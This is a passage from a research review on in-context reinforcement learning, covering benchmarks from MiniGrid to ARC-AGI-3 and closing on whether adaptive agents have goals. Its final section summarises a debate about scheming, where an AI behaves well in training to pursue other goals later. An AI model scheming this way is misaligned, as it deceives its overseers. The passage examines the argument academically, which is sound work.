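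An agent may also store conclusions drawn from old evidence. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on planning tasks inspired by rodent behaviour and found that its strategy matched neither standard model-based planning nor standard model-free learning. The network saved intermediate computations in its memory of past steps and used them to choose actions. In a transformer where each step can draw only on earlier ones, hitting a wall later cannot change what the network has already saved. The network would have to override those results when it chooses an action, which may be harder than discounting a single outdated move.

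One practical advantage of explicit predictions is that a tester can find out why the agent failed. Run and Ding suggest checking the agent's predictions and behaviour separately before the change, just after it and after recovery. If the agent still predicts that the move will work after bumping into the wall, it has not updated on the new evidence. If it predicts the wall correctly but walks into it anyway, its planning is at fault.

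## Entirely new kinds of task, and the effect of broader training

Adding a wall to a familiar task leaves most of the task unchanged. In a harder test, researchers train an agent on several kinds of task and then test it on entirely different kinds, where the goals, the layouts and often the rules are all new. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) does this with a language model, training it on games such as Minesweeper and testing it on others such as Mastermind. The difficulty depends on which skills the new tasks share with the old ones and on how much help the agent gets.

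### New video games, with an expert to copy

Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. In *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on expert play from 12 of the games and tested it on the other four: Climber, Ninja, Plunder and Jumper. Each training sequence contained several episodes from the same level, so earlier episodes were a useful guide to later ones. In the test, the weights stayed fixed and the model received a few expert demonstrations of the level it was about to play. The game sometimes repeated the model's previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so copying the demonstrations exactly would not always work.

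Raparthy and colleagues plot the Procgen scores but don't give exact numbers. The scores rose as the model received more demonstrations, and they were higher than those of transformers trained on single episodes. On Plunder, though, a lookup table did about as well by repeating the expert's action whenever a state from the demonstrations came up again.

This tests imitation more than trial and error. On MiniHack, a set of dungeon tasks the team also used, removing the rewards from the context made almost no difference, whereas the same change reduced an early bandit agent to chance-level performance.

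The Procgen test games also require skills practised in training. Three of the four involve jumping between platforms, and in the training game Coinrun the player crosses gaps and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In the fourth, Plunder, the player fires at enemy ships, and the training set included shooting games such as Starpilot. The images, layouts and rules of the test games were new, but a model trained on the other 12 games had already learned much of what its controls could do.

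The MiniHack results are more informative about when a demonstration helps. After training on 100,000 levels of a single six-room task, the model scored 0.78 out of 1 in an unfamiliar labyrinth when given one demonstration, while a transformer trained on single episodes scored −0.32. The team then trained a model on 12 tasks and checked, for each of several new ones, how often it took the expert's action in states that the demonstration covered. In the labyrinth, it usually matched the expert and scored well. In two large mazes, it rarely matched the expert but scored fairly well, probably because it had trained on a smaller maze and could rely on what it had learned there. In a task where the agent sees a cue and later has to choose the right one of four paths, the model matched most of the expert's actions but scored poorly because it could not recover from a wrong choice.

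On a task that required crossing streams of lava, the model neither matched the expert nor scored well. It had trained on rooms with lava and on crossings blocked by walls, but one demonstration was not enough for it to combine the two.

### New MiniGrid tasks, without an expert

In *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a test that depends on trial and error. They used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent sees only the area around it. Four of the six types of training task require crossing a room to a green square, past walls or lava. The other two involve keys and locked doors, and in one of them the agent must also move a ball out of the way and pick up an object in the next room.

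The CV-ICRL agent extends Algorithm Distillation. At each step it uses its history so far to predict how much reward it can expect, then adds the prediction to its context, where later decisions can use it. The agent received no demonstrations in the test. In each episode, it earns a reward of up to 1 for reaching the goal, with more for reaching it sooner, and nothing if it fails. Each cell in the table gives the share of test tasks solved, followed by the average return per episode.

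| New type | What the training types already required | Algorithm Distillation | CV-ICRL | Decision-Pretrained Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger lava crossing | Smaller lava crossings | 100%, 0.64 | 100%, 0.81 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Key, door and green square, 6×6 | Unlocking a door; reaching a green square | 90%, 0.45 | 100%, 0.76 | 0%, 0.00 |
| Key, door and green square, 8×8 | The same | 100%, 0.44 | 100%, 0.63 | 0%, 0.00 |
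| Four connected rooms | Finding gaps in walls; reaching a green square | 75%, 0.11 | 65%, 0.19 | 25%, 0.23 |

Raparthy and colleagues objected that Algorithm Distillation had not demonstrated generalisation to entirely new tasks. Here, Algorithm Distillation solved nearly all the test tasks in three of the four types, so its earlier narrowness was at least partly due to narrow training. CV-ICRL's returns on those three types were even higher, though below its averages of 0.90 to 0.97 on the six types it had trained on.

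All three of those types reuse trained skills. The larger lava crossing is a harder version of a training type, and the key-and-door tasks require the agent to combine two practised behaviours, unlocking a door and walking to a green square. Raparthy and colleagues' model failed to combine lava and crossings in this way, but it had one demonstration, while CV-ICRL had many episodes to discover what worked.

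The four rooms gave the worst results. They require no new actions, so the difficulty seems to lie in searching and remembering. The agent and the green square can start in any of the rooms, so the agent may have to search for a long time before it receives any reward. The success figures probably count a task as solved if the agent reached the goal at least once. If so, Algorithm Distillation's 75% success rate and average return of 0.11 mean that it found the goal in most layouts but seldom got back to it quickly.

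### New jobs for a robot arm

Meta-World is a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its ML45 test has 45 task families for training and five held out, and the smaller ML10 has ten for training. MetaBFM, which infers rewards by regression, failed a similar test.

Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, report a success rate of over 50% on the held-out families of both ML10 and ML45. Their agent's memory is itself a small network. At each step the agent turns its latest experience into two vectors, k and v, and adjusts the memory's weights slightly to reduce

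½ ‖f(k) − v‖²,

where f is the memory network. It discards these weights at the end of the episode but keeps a summary of the episode to consult later. Some weights therefore change during the test, but only the ones that serve as memory. The rest of the network stays fixed, so this still counts as in-context learning under the definition used here.

METTA's success rate was up to about 40 percentage points higher than those of rival methods, including RL² and VariBAD. All the agents had the same amount of training experience, so some of the gap may reflect how quickly each method trains. An average of just over 50% across five families is hard to interpret, since an agent could reach it by solving two or three of them nearly every time and failing at the rest.

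The agent receives no demonstrations in these tests, but it does see the coordinates of the goal, so it mostly has to work out what kind of task it is doing. Najar and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the memory updates within each episode, which made little difference on ML10 but considerably reduced performance on a pushing task where the goal was hidden. Summaries of earlier episodes mattered more on ML10, where a version without them succeeded only about 30% of the time on the held-out families.

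Najar and colleagues explain the ML10 result by saying that the agent mainly needs to identify the task family. But the test families are new to the agent, so it can only notice that they resemble familiar ones. When they plotted the agent's internal summaries, those for the test tasks lay close to those for related training tasks. They take this as a sign of generalisation beyond memorisation, but the same pattern would be expected if the agent treated each new task as the most similar old one. ML10 makes this easy, because agents train on opening a door and closing a drawer, and the test tasks include closing a door and opening a drawer.

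### Three ways to make training broader

If agents succeed mainly on new tasks that resemble old ones, an obvious remedy is to train them on a much wider range. One inexpensive way is to disguise the same task many times over. Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, but multiplied its observations by a random matrix M:

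o′ = M · o.

The researchers used matrices to turn each input from a cart-pole task into an arbitrary mixture of the cart's position and the pole's angle. They scrambled the actions in a similar way and drew new matrices for each task. The network therefore could not store in its weights what each input meant, just as Headless-AD could not store the meaning of an action. The agent improved over repeated attempts and kept improving beyond the number it had in training.

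Lu and colleagues then trained an agent on several simulated control tasks at once, all disguised with random matrices in this way, and tested it on five others. It transferred well to some tasks with new rewards and dynamics but failed to swing up a pendulum, where the observations, actions and reward were all unfamiliar. Random matrices change how a task looks to the agent but not its underlying dynamics. Training on many disguised tasks should therefore make an agent good at working out unfamiliar sensors and controls, but there is no particular reason to expect it to prepare the agent for unfamiliar dynamics.

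DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (2023) trained on a broader range of actual tasks in XLand 2.0, the procedurally generated 3D world, with a curriculum that favoured tasks near the limit of its ability. Raparthy and colleagues describe it as learning new tasks from a few attempts after training on billions of others, and class its generalisation as out-of-distribution in states, rewards and dynamics. The scale of the training makes that label hard to assess. A held-out task from the same generator may combine rules in a new way even though the agent has met every rule, and most pairs of rules, many times in training. The held-out task would then be a much larger version of the dark room with an unseen pairing of key and door.

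In *OmniRL*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) took the most abstract approach, replacing recognisable worlds with 584,000 randomly generated decision processes, each with five actions and between 16 and 128 states. Each process consists of a table of transition probabilities and a matching table of rewards. Filling the tables purely at random usually produces trivial tasks, so the generator first places the states and actions at random points in an abstract space, then derives the tables from those points.

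The model learns to predict good actions from histories that many policies produced, much as the Decision-Pretrained Transformer does. State 7 in one task is unrelated to state 7 in the next, so the model must work out from its context what each action does and where the rewards are.

Wang and colleagues then tested the model, without changing its weights, on Gymnasium, a standard collection of reinforcement-learning problems. The model had to cross a frozen lake, walk along a cliff, swing up a pendulum and play a two-player game. They tested it with no demonstrations, with imperfect ones and with expert ones. They show most scores only in plots and describe the results as strong on most tasks. The model did worse on the pendulum under Earth's gravity than under weaker gravity.

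The team gave the model considerable help with the format of these tasks. They divided the pendulum's continuous range of positions and speeds into 60 states, and found that adjusting the rewards to guide the model better was important. *ICR-RL* (2025) also criticises OmniRL for relying on huge amounts of specialised training and for working only in discrete environments.

Lu and colleagues' agent and OmniRL both struggled with a pendulum, plausibly for the same reason, though this may be a coincidence. At full gravity the motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. Wang and colleagues suspect that random exploration is not enough to get it upright. If so, the failure may be due as much to poor exploration as to an unfamiliar task.

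### Why broad training can slow learning

An agent that expects only a few tasks can quickly recognise which one it faces. Suppose every world has 16 states and five actions, and each action in each state always leads to the same randomly chosen next state. An agent that knows it is in one of 100 such worlds can compare its observations with all of them. Each wrong world has a 1/16 chance of matching the result of any given move, so about six wrong worlds remain after the first move (99/16) and almost none after the third (99/16³, or 0.02). The agent can then use a stored solution. An agent that has to be ready for any world has 16 × 5 = 80 facts to discover. It can often do well without knowing all of them, but rarely when it knows only three.

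Wang and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. They generated 128,000 training histories from 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 128,000 tasks, and measured how well the resulting models predicted good actions as their context grew.

| Number of training tasks | Tasks from training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Adapts very quickly | Does not generalise |
| 1,000 | Increasingly relies on stored solutions | Adapts at first, but loses this ability with further training |
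| Largest numbers | Adapts more slowly | Adapts, given enough context |

The most surprising result came from training on 1,000 tasks, where the ability to learn new tasks appeared after about 10,000 iterations and then faded as training continued. Someone who tested the model only at the end would wrongly conclude that 1,000 tasks were too few to produce the ability at all.

Wang and colleagues build on work by Kirsch and colleagues on general-purpose in-context learning. According to Raparthy and colleagues, a 2022 supervised-learning study by Kirsch's team found that as the number of tasks and the size of the model grew, there were sharp transitions from memorising examples to memorising tasks, and then to generalising.

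The disadvantage of broad training is partly a result of how Wang and colleagues set up the comparison. Each task supplied 1,280 histories when there were 100 training tasks, but only one when there were 128,000, so even the training tasks were barely familiar. In principle, a Bayesian agent could keep most of the advantages of both narrow and broad training. If it gave half its prior probability to 100 favourite worlds and the other half to everything else, each favourite would have half the prior it has for the narrow agent. In the example, a single move favours the true world over a wrong one by 16 to 1, so one extra move would more than make up for the halved prior. Training on a few common tasks mixed with a great many rare ones might teach a network to do something similar, although the common tasks could also make it rely on stored solutions again.

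### A general procedure, or a larger region to interpolate in?

Wang and colleagues, who designed their training to produce a general learning rule, argue that enough variety produces a general ability to learn in context. They suspect that many existing benchmarks measure only task identification. The opposing view is that variety only enlarges the region within which the agent can interpolate. Results from Raparthy and colleagues provide some support for this view. Their MiniHack scores improved as they went from one training task to eight but not from eight to 12, and they suggest that the benefit may depend on how similar the training and test tasks are. However, they kept the total number of levels at about 100,000, so adding tasks left fewer levels of each, which could also have caused the plateau.

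Wang and colleagues' comparison of training on 100 tasks with training on 128,000 is the best evidence against the crudest form of interpolation, in which an agent looks up the nearest training task. In the simplified worlds above, an agent with a list of 128,000 tasks could identify the right one in about five moves, because 16⁵ is over a million. It would be very fast on tasks from its list and fail on others. The broadly trained model was slower on familiar tasks but succeeded on new ones, which suggests that it had learned something other than the list.

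The comparison cannot rule out a more sophisticated form of interpolation, because the new tasks came from the same generator as the old ones. A Bayesian agent whose prior matched the generator, rather than the particular tasks it had produced, would also start slowly and then succeed. To distinguish that agent from one with a general procedure, a tester needs tasks that the generator would not produce.

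The Gymnasium tests come closer to this. Nobody designed the random tables to resemble lakes or cliffs, and the model could not have looked up the solutions. With 16 states, five actions and fixed outcomes, there are 16⁸⁰ possible worlds, or about 10⁹⁶, so the 584,000 used in training are a negligible share. But Wang and colleagues point out that random tables can in theory represent any discrete decision process. The frozen lake has 16 states and their version of the pendulum has 60, both within the trained range. The tests can therefore be described either as far from anything in training or as inside the support of the training distribution, and both sides can cite the successes as evidence.

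Both sides can also explain the results on MiniGrid and Meta-World. An agent could solve the key-and-door tasks by joining two trained behaviours or by working out a new plan from its failures, and the scores would look the same. METTA's new families are close to its old ones, which slightly favours interpolation, but a general learner might also represent similar tasks in similar ways. The failures on the pendulum and the four rooms are inconclusive too, because both tasks require a long search for reward, and a general learning procedure can be bad at searching.

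A more decisive test would break an assumption that every training task shared. OmniRL trained only on worlds that never change and whose state is fully visible. A tester could hide part of the state, for example by adding an invisible switch that changes where the agent's actions lead. OmniRL would probably do badly, but so would ordinary Q-learning, which relies on the same assumptions. It is therefore more useful to ask which class of problems a procedure covers than whether it is general. OmniRL plausibly covers small, unchanging, fully visible worlds with discrete states, a far wider class than dark rooms with a key and a door.

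That class includes a simple version of the pushable block. In a 3×3 room, the agent can be in any of nine cells and the block in any of the other eight, which makes 72 states, well within OmniRL's range. OmniRL would treat a move that shifts the block like any other transition and could in principle learn to use it by trial and error, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. The model would probably have to learn much of what pushing does separately for each position, because its random training worlds did little to teach it that a block which moves in one cell will also move in the next. An agent trained in rooms with blocks could learn that rule once and apply it everywhere, but pushing would then no longer be new to it.

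## Language models in unfamiliar interactive tasks

Laskin and colleagues could list every room their agent had trained in, so they knew which test rooms were new. Nobody can do this for a language model, which first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text that includes the rules of many games, walkthroughs, source code and discussions of strategy. Any later reinforcement learning builds on what the model learned from that text.

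Training on large amounts of text also makes it unclear what it means for a task to lie in the support of the training distribution. A model may never have played Mastermind, in which the player has to deduce a hidden code, but its training data probably included the rules and some good strategies. If it plays well, it may be applying what it learned in training, learning from its guesses during the game, or both. Researchers who want to claim that a task is new therefore have to build one that did not exist when the model was trained, or argue that nothing in the training data would have helped. The second is difficult when the developer doesn't publish that data.

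### Larger frozen lakes

Rentschler and Roberts, whose agent recovered when its map changed mid-test, also tested it on larger maps than it had trained on. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and trained a small set of added weights to estimate the future reward of each possible move. The game was Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The model was given only the number of its current tile, and a reward of 1 if it reached the goal and 0 otherwise.

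The training data came from 250 maps with sides of about 3 to 5 tiles. On 50 new maps of that size, the model reached the goal in about 10% of early episodes and 90% of later ones. On 50 maps with sides of 6 or 7 tiles, it had only limited success but improved over the episodes.

Larger maps have longer routes, and they probably also change how moves appear in the model's input. If the game numbers its tiles row by row, a step down adds the map's width to the tile number. That width was always 3, 4 or 5 in training, but is 6 or 7 on the larger maps. Even partial success on them is notable, because the model had to handle both changes.

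The test procedure may account for some of the improvement, though. Rentschler and Roberts forced the model to explore by making random moves, which they phased out over the first 20 episodes. Random moves often end in a hole, so success could rise as they were phased out even if the model learned very little. This hardly matters on the small maps, because the model could not see the goal or the holes and is unlikely to have reached 90% success without learning where they were. That argument is weaker on the larger maps, where success stayed lower. Erasing the history between episodes would show how much of the rise came from learning.

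Most of the failures came from poor exploration. The model avoided holes but often walked the same loop until it ran out of steps, without seeing part of the map. It did much better when the evidence was already in its context. On ten maps, the researchers gave it two recorded paths that crossed, only one of which led to the goal. It had to start along one path and switch to the other, and it did so successfully on all ten maps.

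Llama's training data probably also included material about Frozen Lake, a standard exercise with public code and documentation. The researchers used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves so that the model could draw on prior knowledge. They did not train a copy without that knowledge, so its effect is unknown.

### Three attempts at a new game

Rentschler and Roberts propose one remedy for poor exploration, which is to reward a move for what it makes possible in later episodes. ORBIT, introduced in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, does this with language models, much as RL² did with small networks. The model gets three attempts at the same task and keeps the full transcript. Its reward is the number of attempts that succeed.

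The training games were Minesweeper, Blackjack, Hangman, Wordle and rock-paper-scissors. The test games were Mastermind and Maze, with 256 puzzles each. In Mastermind, the model has three guesses per attempt to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. In Maze, it sees only the four neighbouring cells and has nine moves to reach the goal. The researchers compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters: the original, one trained on the same games with ordinary reinforcement learning (a single attempt at a time), and one trained with ORBIT.

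| Version | Maze, success on third attempt | Mastermind, success on third attempt | New states visited on second attempt, after one failure | New states visited on third attempt, after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 27% | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 | 1.48 |

The ORBIT version improved from each attempt to the next in both games, while the version with ordinary training soon levelled off or got worse. The researchers also trained models with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. Larger models did better mainly on the third attempt and, to a lesser extent, on the second. First attempts barely improved with size and could get worse with the largest model. This pattern would be expected if the larger models spent more of the first attempt exploring. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2,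 a far more powerful OpenAI model that had no ORBIT training. However, to compare sizes, the researchers used the checkpoint of each model that had the highest third-attempt success on the test games, which somewhat inflates the results.

Knowledge of the test games cannot explain these differences by itself, because all three versions share the same pretraining. Better exploration is a plausible explanation in Maze, the game least like the training games, but most of that improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for about 80% of the increase in new states on the second attempt and 70% of the gain in success on the third, so training across attempts added fairly little in this game.

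ORBIT training greatly improved performance on Mastermind, but Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, one of the training games. In both, the player guesses a hidden sequence and gets feedback on correct and misplaced symbols. Familiarity with this kind of puzzle was not enough, because ordinary training also included Wordle and lowered the Mastermind score. The ORBIT version had practised carrying clues about a hidden word from one attempt to the next, which is almost exactly what Mastermind requires. Training another version without Wordle would show how much that practice mattered.

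The model also had very little to discover about how the games worked. The prompt explained the aim, the permitted moves and the feedback, and told the model to use information from earlier attempts, so only the code or the map was unknown. There are 120 possible codes (6 × 5 × 4), and the first guess leaves at most 36. A player who kept track of the feedback would almost always know the code by the third attempt, after six guesses. The model's 59% is a large improvement but well below what such a player would achieve.

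### Games with no instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of games, created by an in-house studio, in which the rules are hidden as well as the layout. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. The available actions vary by game and can include up to five keys, undoing the last move and selecting a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or how to win. Language models are told in the prompt only that they are playing a game and should win it.

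Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic interaction, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered so far. The games draw on simple ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and things that pursue goals, and they avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. The designers also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

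The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a public competition. The private games are harder and deliberately rely on different mechanisms from the public ones. This is a serious attempt to make the test novel, although the designers could only ensure that the games differ from those they knew about.

The human baseline comes from members of the public, ten of whom tried each game without instructions. A game qualified if at least two of them solved every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game passed this test, and a typical person would probably fail some of them. For each level, the baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that needs a actions scores

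(h/a)²

on that level, with a cap slightly above 1. Twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15.

The score counts only actions in the game, and a model can reason for any length of time before each one. The score therefore measures how much experience the model needs, but not how much computation it uses.

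### From below 1% to the ceiling

The scores rose very quickly. The table combines figures from the foundation's paper, TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The third column gives the harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and access to tools.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
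|---|---|---|---|
| March, as revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's own context management | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider's own context management | 100% |

A score of 0.50% is very low, even for this formula. A model that cleared only the first of five levels in every game would score 6.7% if it used as many actions as a human, and about 0.5% if it used almost four times as many.

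The formula also makes progress look more sudden than it may have been. Suppose a model clears every level but uses three times as many actions as the baseline, which earns it 11%. If it halves that number, its score quadruples to 44%, although it could already solve every game. Still, a model that solves nothing scores zero, and GPT-6 Astra was much better at these games than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring eight times as much on the same harness.

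With its provider's context management, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they could solve the games. It now describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

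A model that learns a game in half as many actions as a person must have a prior that suits such games well. Astra could have acquired that prior from general knowledge of objects, movement and games, or from practice on many similar games. The number of actions it takes does not distinguish between these two sources.

### What the model is allowed to remember

Astra's two September results came from the same weights. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories to fit in context. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

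| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the notation π(a | s, C), the harness determines what the context C contains. The comparison suggests that Astra can usually infer the rules of these games but often loses what it inferred when the harness discards its reasoning. For example, if the model infers that touching a certain block rotates a shape, on the Standard harness it has to record this in its notes or work it out again later. Discarding the reasoning resembles resetting part of RL²'s memory in the middle of a task.

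Token use and running time fit this explanation. On the game runs that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and took less than a third of the time, as expected if the model no longer repeated earlier work. The explanation might also account for why low reasoning effort scored worse than none on the Standard harness. A model with no hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With a little hidden reasoning, the model may reach its conclusions in text that is then lost. At higher effort, better reasoning on each move could outweigh this loss.

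OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier OpenAI model also benefited. The two settings preserved GPT-5.6's reasoning and compressed its history. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first.

A low score on the Standard harness is weak evidence that a model cannot adapt. A high score with another harness may also be misleading if the harness's builders supplied the strategy. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with the harness in a version of one game, but in another it scored 0% with and without the harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from the chip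 maker Nvidia. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter because it uses general features that any developer can switch on.

### Search written by the model

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For each game, Astra built its own tools, including programs that read the board, simulated the rules and searched for a sequence of moves. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

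This is a more explicit version of the in-context planning that Son and colleagues built into their agents. Once the rules are in the program, an ordinary search algorithm can solve new layouts without further help from the model. Only the model's account of the rules has to adapt, and the model writes that account from observation and corrects it when a prediction fails. This is clearly learning from context. But mazes with guards are common in video games, even though the studio tried to avoid familiar designs, so Astra may have recognised the type of game and filled in the details.

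A system can also make some progress by searching without much understanding. In a 2025 preview of the benchmark, the winning entry used a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen, and it scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%. According to the foundation's paper, both entries explored as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination by chance.

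Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, so long hidden reasoning cannot fully explain its results. It could still plan in its visible replies, and its notes were often compact lists of objects, rules and moves to make in order.

### Better adaptation or better preparation

The rapid gains are strong evidence against a fixed limit on how well language models can adapt to new tasks. In its March paper, the foundation argued that these models' reasoning remains tied to what they already know, and that they were still far from the highly efficient adaptation that produces major innovations. Within six months, a model was beating the human baseline on private games designed to expose this weakness. This shows that a language model can discover unfamiliar rules in a small game, though the foundation may still be right about innovation.

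The cause of the gains is less clear. The foundation describes how developers could prepare a model for its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. They could have a model generate and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. With enough practice puzzles, almost every private puzzle would be close to one in training, even if the developers never saw the private set.

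The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the prompt neither named the benchmark nor explained the code, but the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This strongly suggests that its training included material about these puzzles, though it does not show that the model had trained on millions of them.

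The same method could work for ARC-AGI-3, because a program can check whether a player has won. The foundation says its official leaderboard focuses on systems without special preparation and tries to discount gains from training on lookalike games. But it tests commercial models through their developers' servers and cannot inspect their training data. By September 2026, some of the public games had also been available to developers for over a year. None of this shows that OpenAI trained Astra on lookalikes, and ARC Prize does not discuss this possibility in its analysis.

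A system prepared for a particular kind of game can score highly on unseen games of that kind. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which had also won the 2025 preview, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56%. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, a press release from the second-placed team, that team finished 1.40 points behind. These entries ran offline and were built for this benchmark. They scored higher than Astra did on the Standard harness, though on different private games and under different conditions. Some of the entries may have updated their weights during the test, which would not count as in-context learning.

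This resembles the dispute over task diversity, but here nobody outside the developer knows what the training tasks were. One way to settle the dispute is to train two copies of the same model, only one of them on games resembling those in the test, and compare their scores on the private set. If the copy without that training did nearly as well, targeted practice could not explain the result.

Another test, as with OmniRL, is to change something all the games share. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic and wait for the player to move, and each has a definite way to win. A new set could include actions that sometimes fail, or rules that change partway through a level. A model that had mainly learned how ARC-AGI-3 games work would do much worse on these than on the original set. Testing people on the same games could show how much of the drop came from added difficulty.

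## Whether this adaptation is flexible pursuit of an end

When an agent keeps reaching the door after its usual path has closed, it is natural to say that reaching the door is its goal. This reasoning is the argument from equifinality:

- If a system reaches the same end by new means whenever its old means fail, the best explanation is that it has that end.
- In-context learners reach the same ends by new means whenever their old means fail.
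- Therefore in-context learners have ends.

In-context learners often find new means to an end, but not always. Algorithm Distillation, for example, did worse when researchers reordered its actions. Whether finding new means is evidence that these agents flexibly pursue an end depends on where the means came from.

### Fixed ends and varying means

The general premise is much older than AI. William James used it in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to mark out what psychologists should study. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo heads for Juliet just as directly, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James called this pattern "the fixed end, the varying means", and he made the pursuit of ends and the choice of means his criterion for the presence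 of a mind.

James recognised that a useful result is not enough to show purpose, since most people suppose that plants grow and animals digest food without intending to. Physiologists therefore checked whether the result stayed the same after they altered the machinery that produced it. In the standard case, acid irritates a headless frog's right knee, and the frog wipes it away with its right foot. If the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes took this as a sign of purpose. They argued that a mere machine would not switch feet, just as pulling the trigger for a shotgun's empty right barrel does not fire the left one. James reported their inference without endorsing it. He also conceded that to an outside observer even a reflex, such as blinking when a cinder enters the eye, would seem to pass his test.

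McDougall (1912), in *Psychology*, emphasised persistence. He contrasted a billiard ball, which moves when pushed and stops when its momentum runs out, with a guinea pig on a lawn, which runs back to its hole. If someone puts an obstacle in the guinea pig's way, it tries to get round or over the obstacle until it succeeds or is exhausted. McDougall found "persistent striving with variation of means" even in worms. In a later chapter of *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he added that the striving stops once the animal attains its goal.

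That chapter also distinguishes capacities from the impulses that put them to use. A parent may recite nursery rhymes learned in childhood after not thinking of them for decades. The parent had the capacity all along but no impulse to use it. Likewise, an agent can have a skill but no end that it would serve, or an end but not the skill to reach it.

Fritz Heider's *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958) brought the pattern into the study of how people explain one another's behaviour and called it equifinality. Psychologists still use the term. In *Preferred Levels of Agency*, Dubourg, Chevallier and Chambon use it to mean that many different actions can serve one abstract goal, and they note that more abstract goals allow a wider choice of means.

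Whether a means counts as new depends on how abstractly one describes it, which complicates the argument. In an unseen Dark Key-to-Door room, the agent may move in a sequence it has never used, but it still walks to a key and then to a door, as it did in every training room. Almost any success involves new means if described movement by movement. The argument has force only if the means are new at the level of what training required the agent to do.

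### Goals as causes or as summaries

People also disagree about what it would mean for such an agent to have an end. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, distinguish goal realists from goal reductionists and place themselves among the reductionists. Realists hold that a goal is a distinct fact about a system's internals that explains its behaviour. Reductionists hold that the system has learned many responses, each triggered by particular circumstances, and that talk of goals is a convenient summary of the overall pattern.

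The dispute arose from an argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. According to this argument, a huge variety of goals would lead an AI to scheme and relatively few would not, so training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that similar reasoning would show that neural networks always memorise their training data, because far more functions fit only the training examples than fit both those and new ones, yet networks usually generalise. A defender of the argument could answer that such counting is valid only for things that cause behaviour, which would include goals if goal realism were true. Belrose and Pope criticise goal realism to block this answer, but Belrose later called that criticism "an argument in the alternative", which their main case does not need.

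One argument for treating behaviour as more basic than goals is that a goal cannot change without some change in what the system would do in some possible situation. Its proponents admit that the argument is not conclusive. The dependence is plausible, but it does not show whether behaviour explains goals or goals explain behaviour. A glass cannot become less fragile without some change in what would happen if someone dropped it, yet the structure of the glass explains why it breaks.

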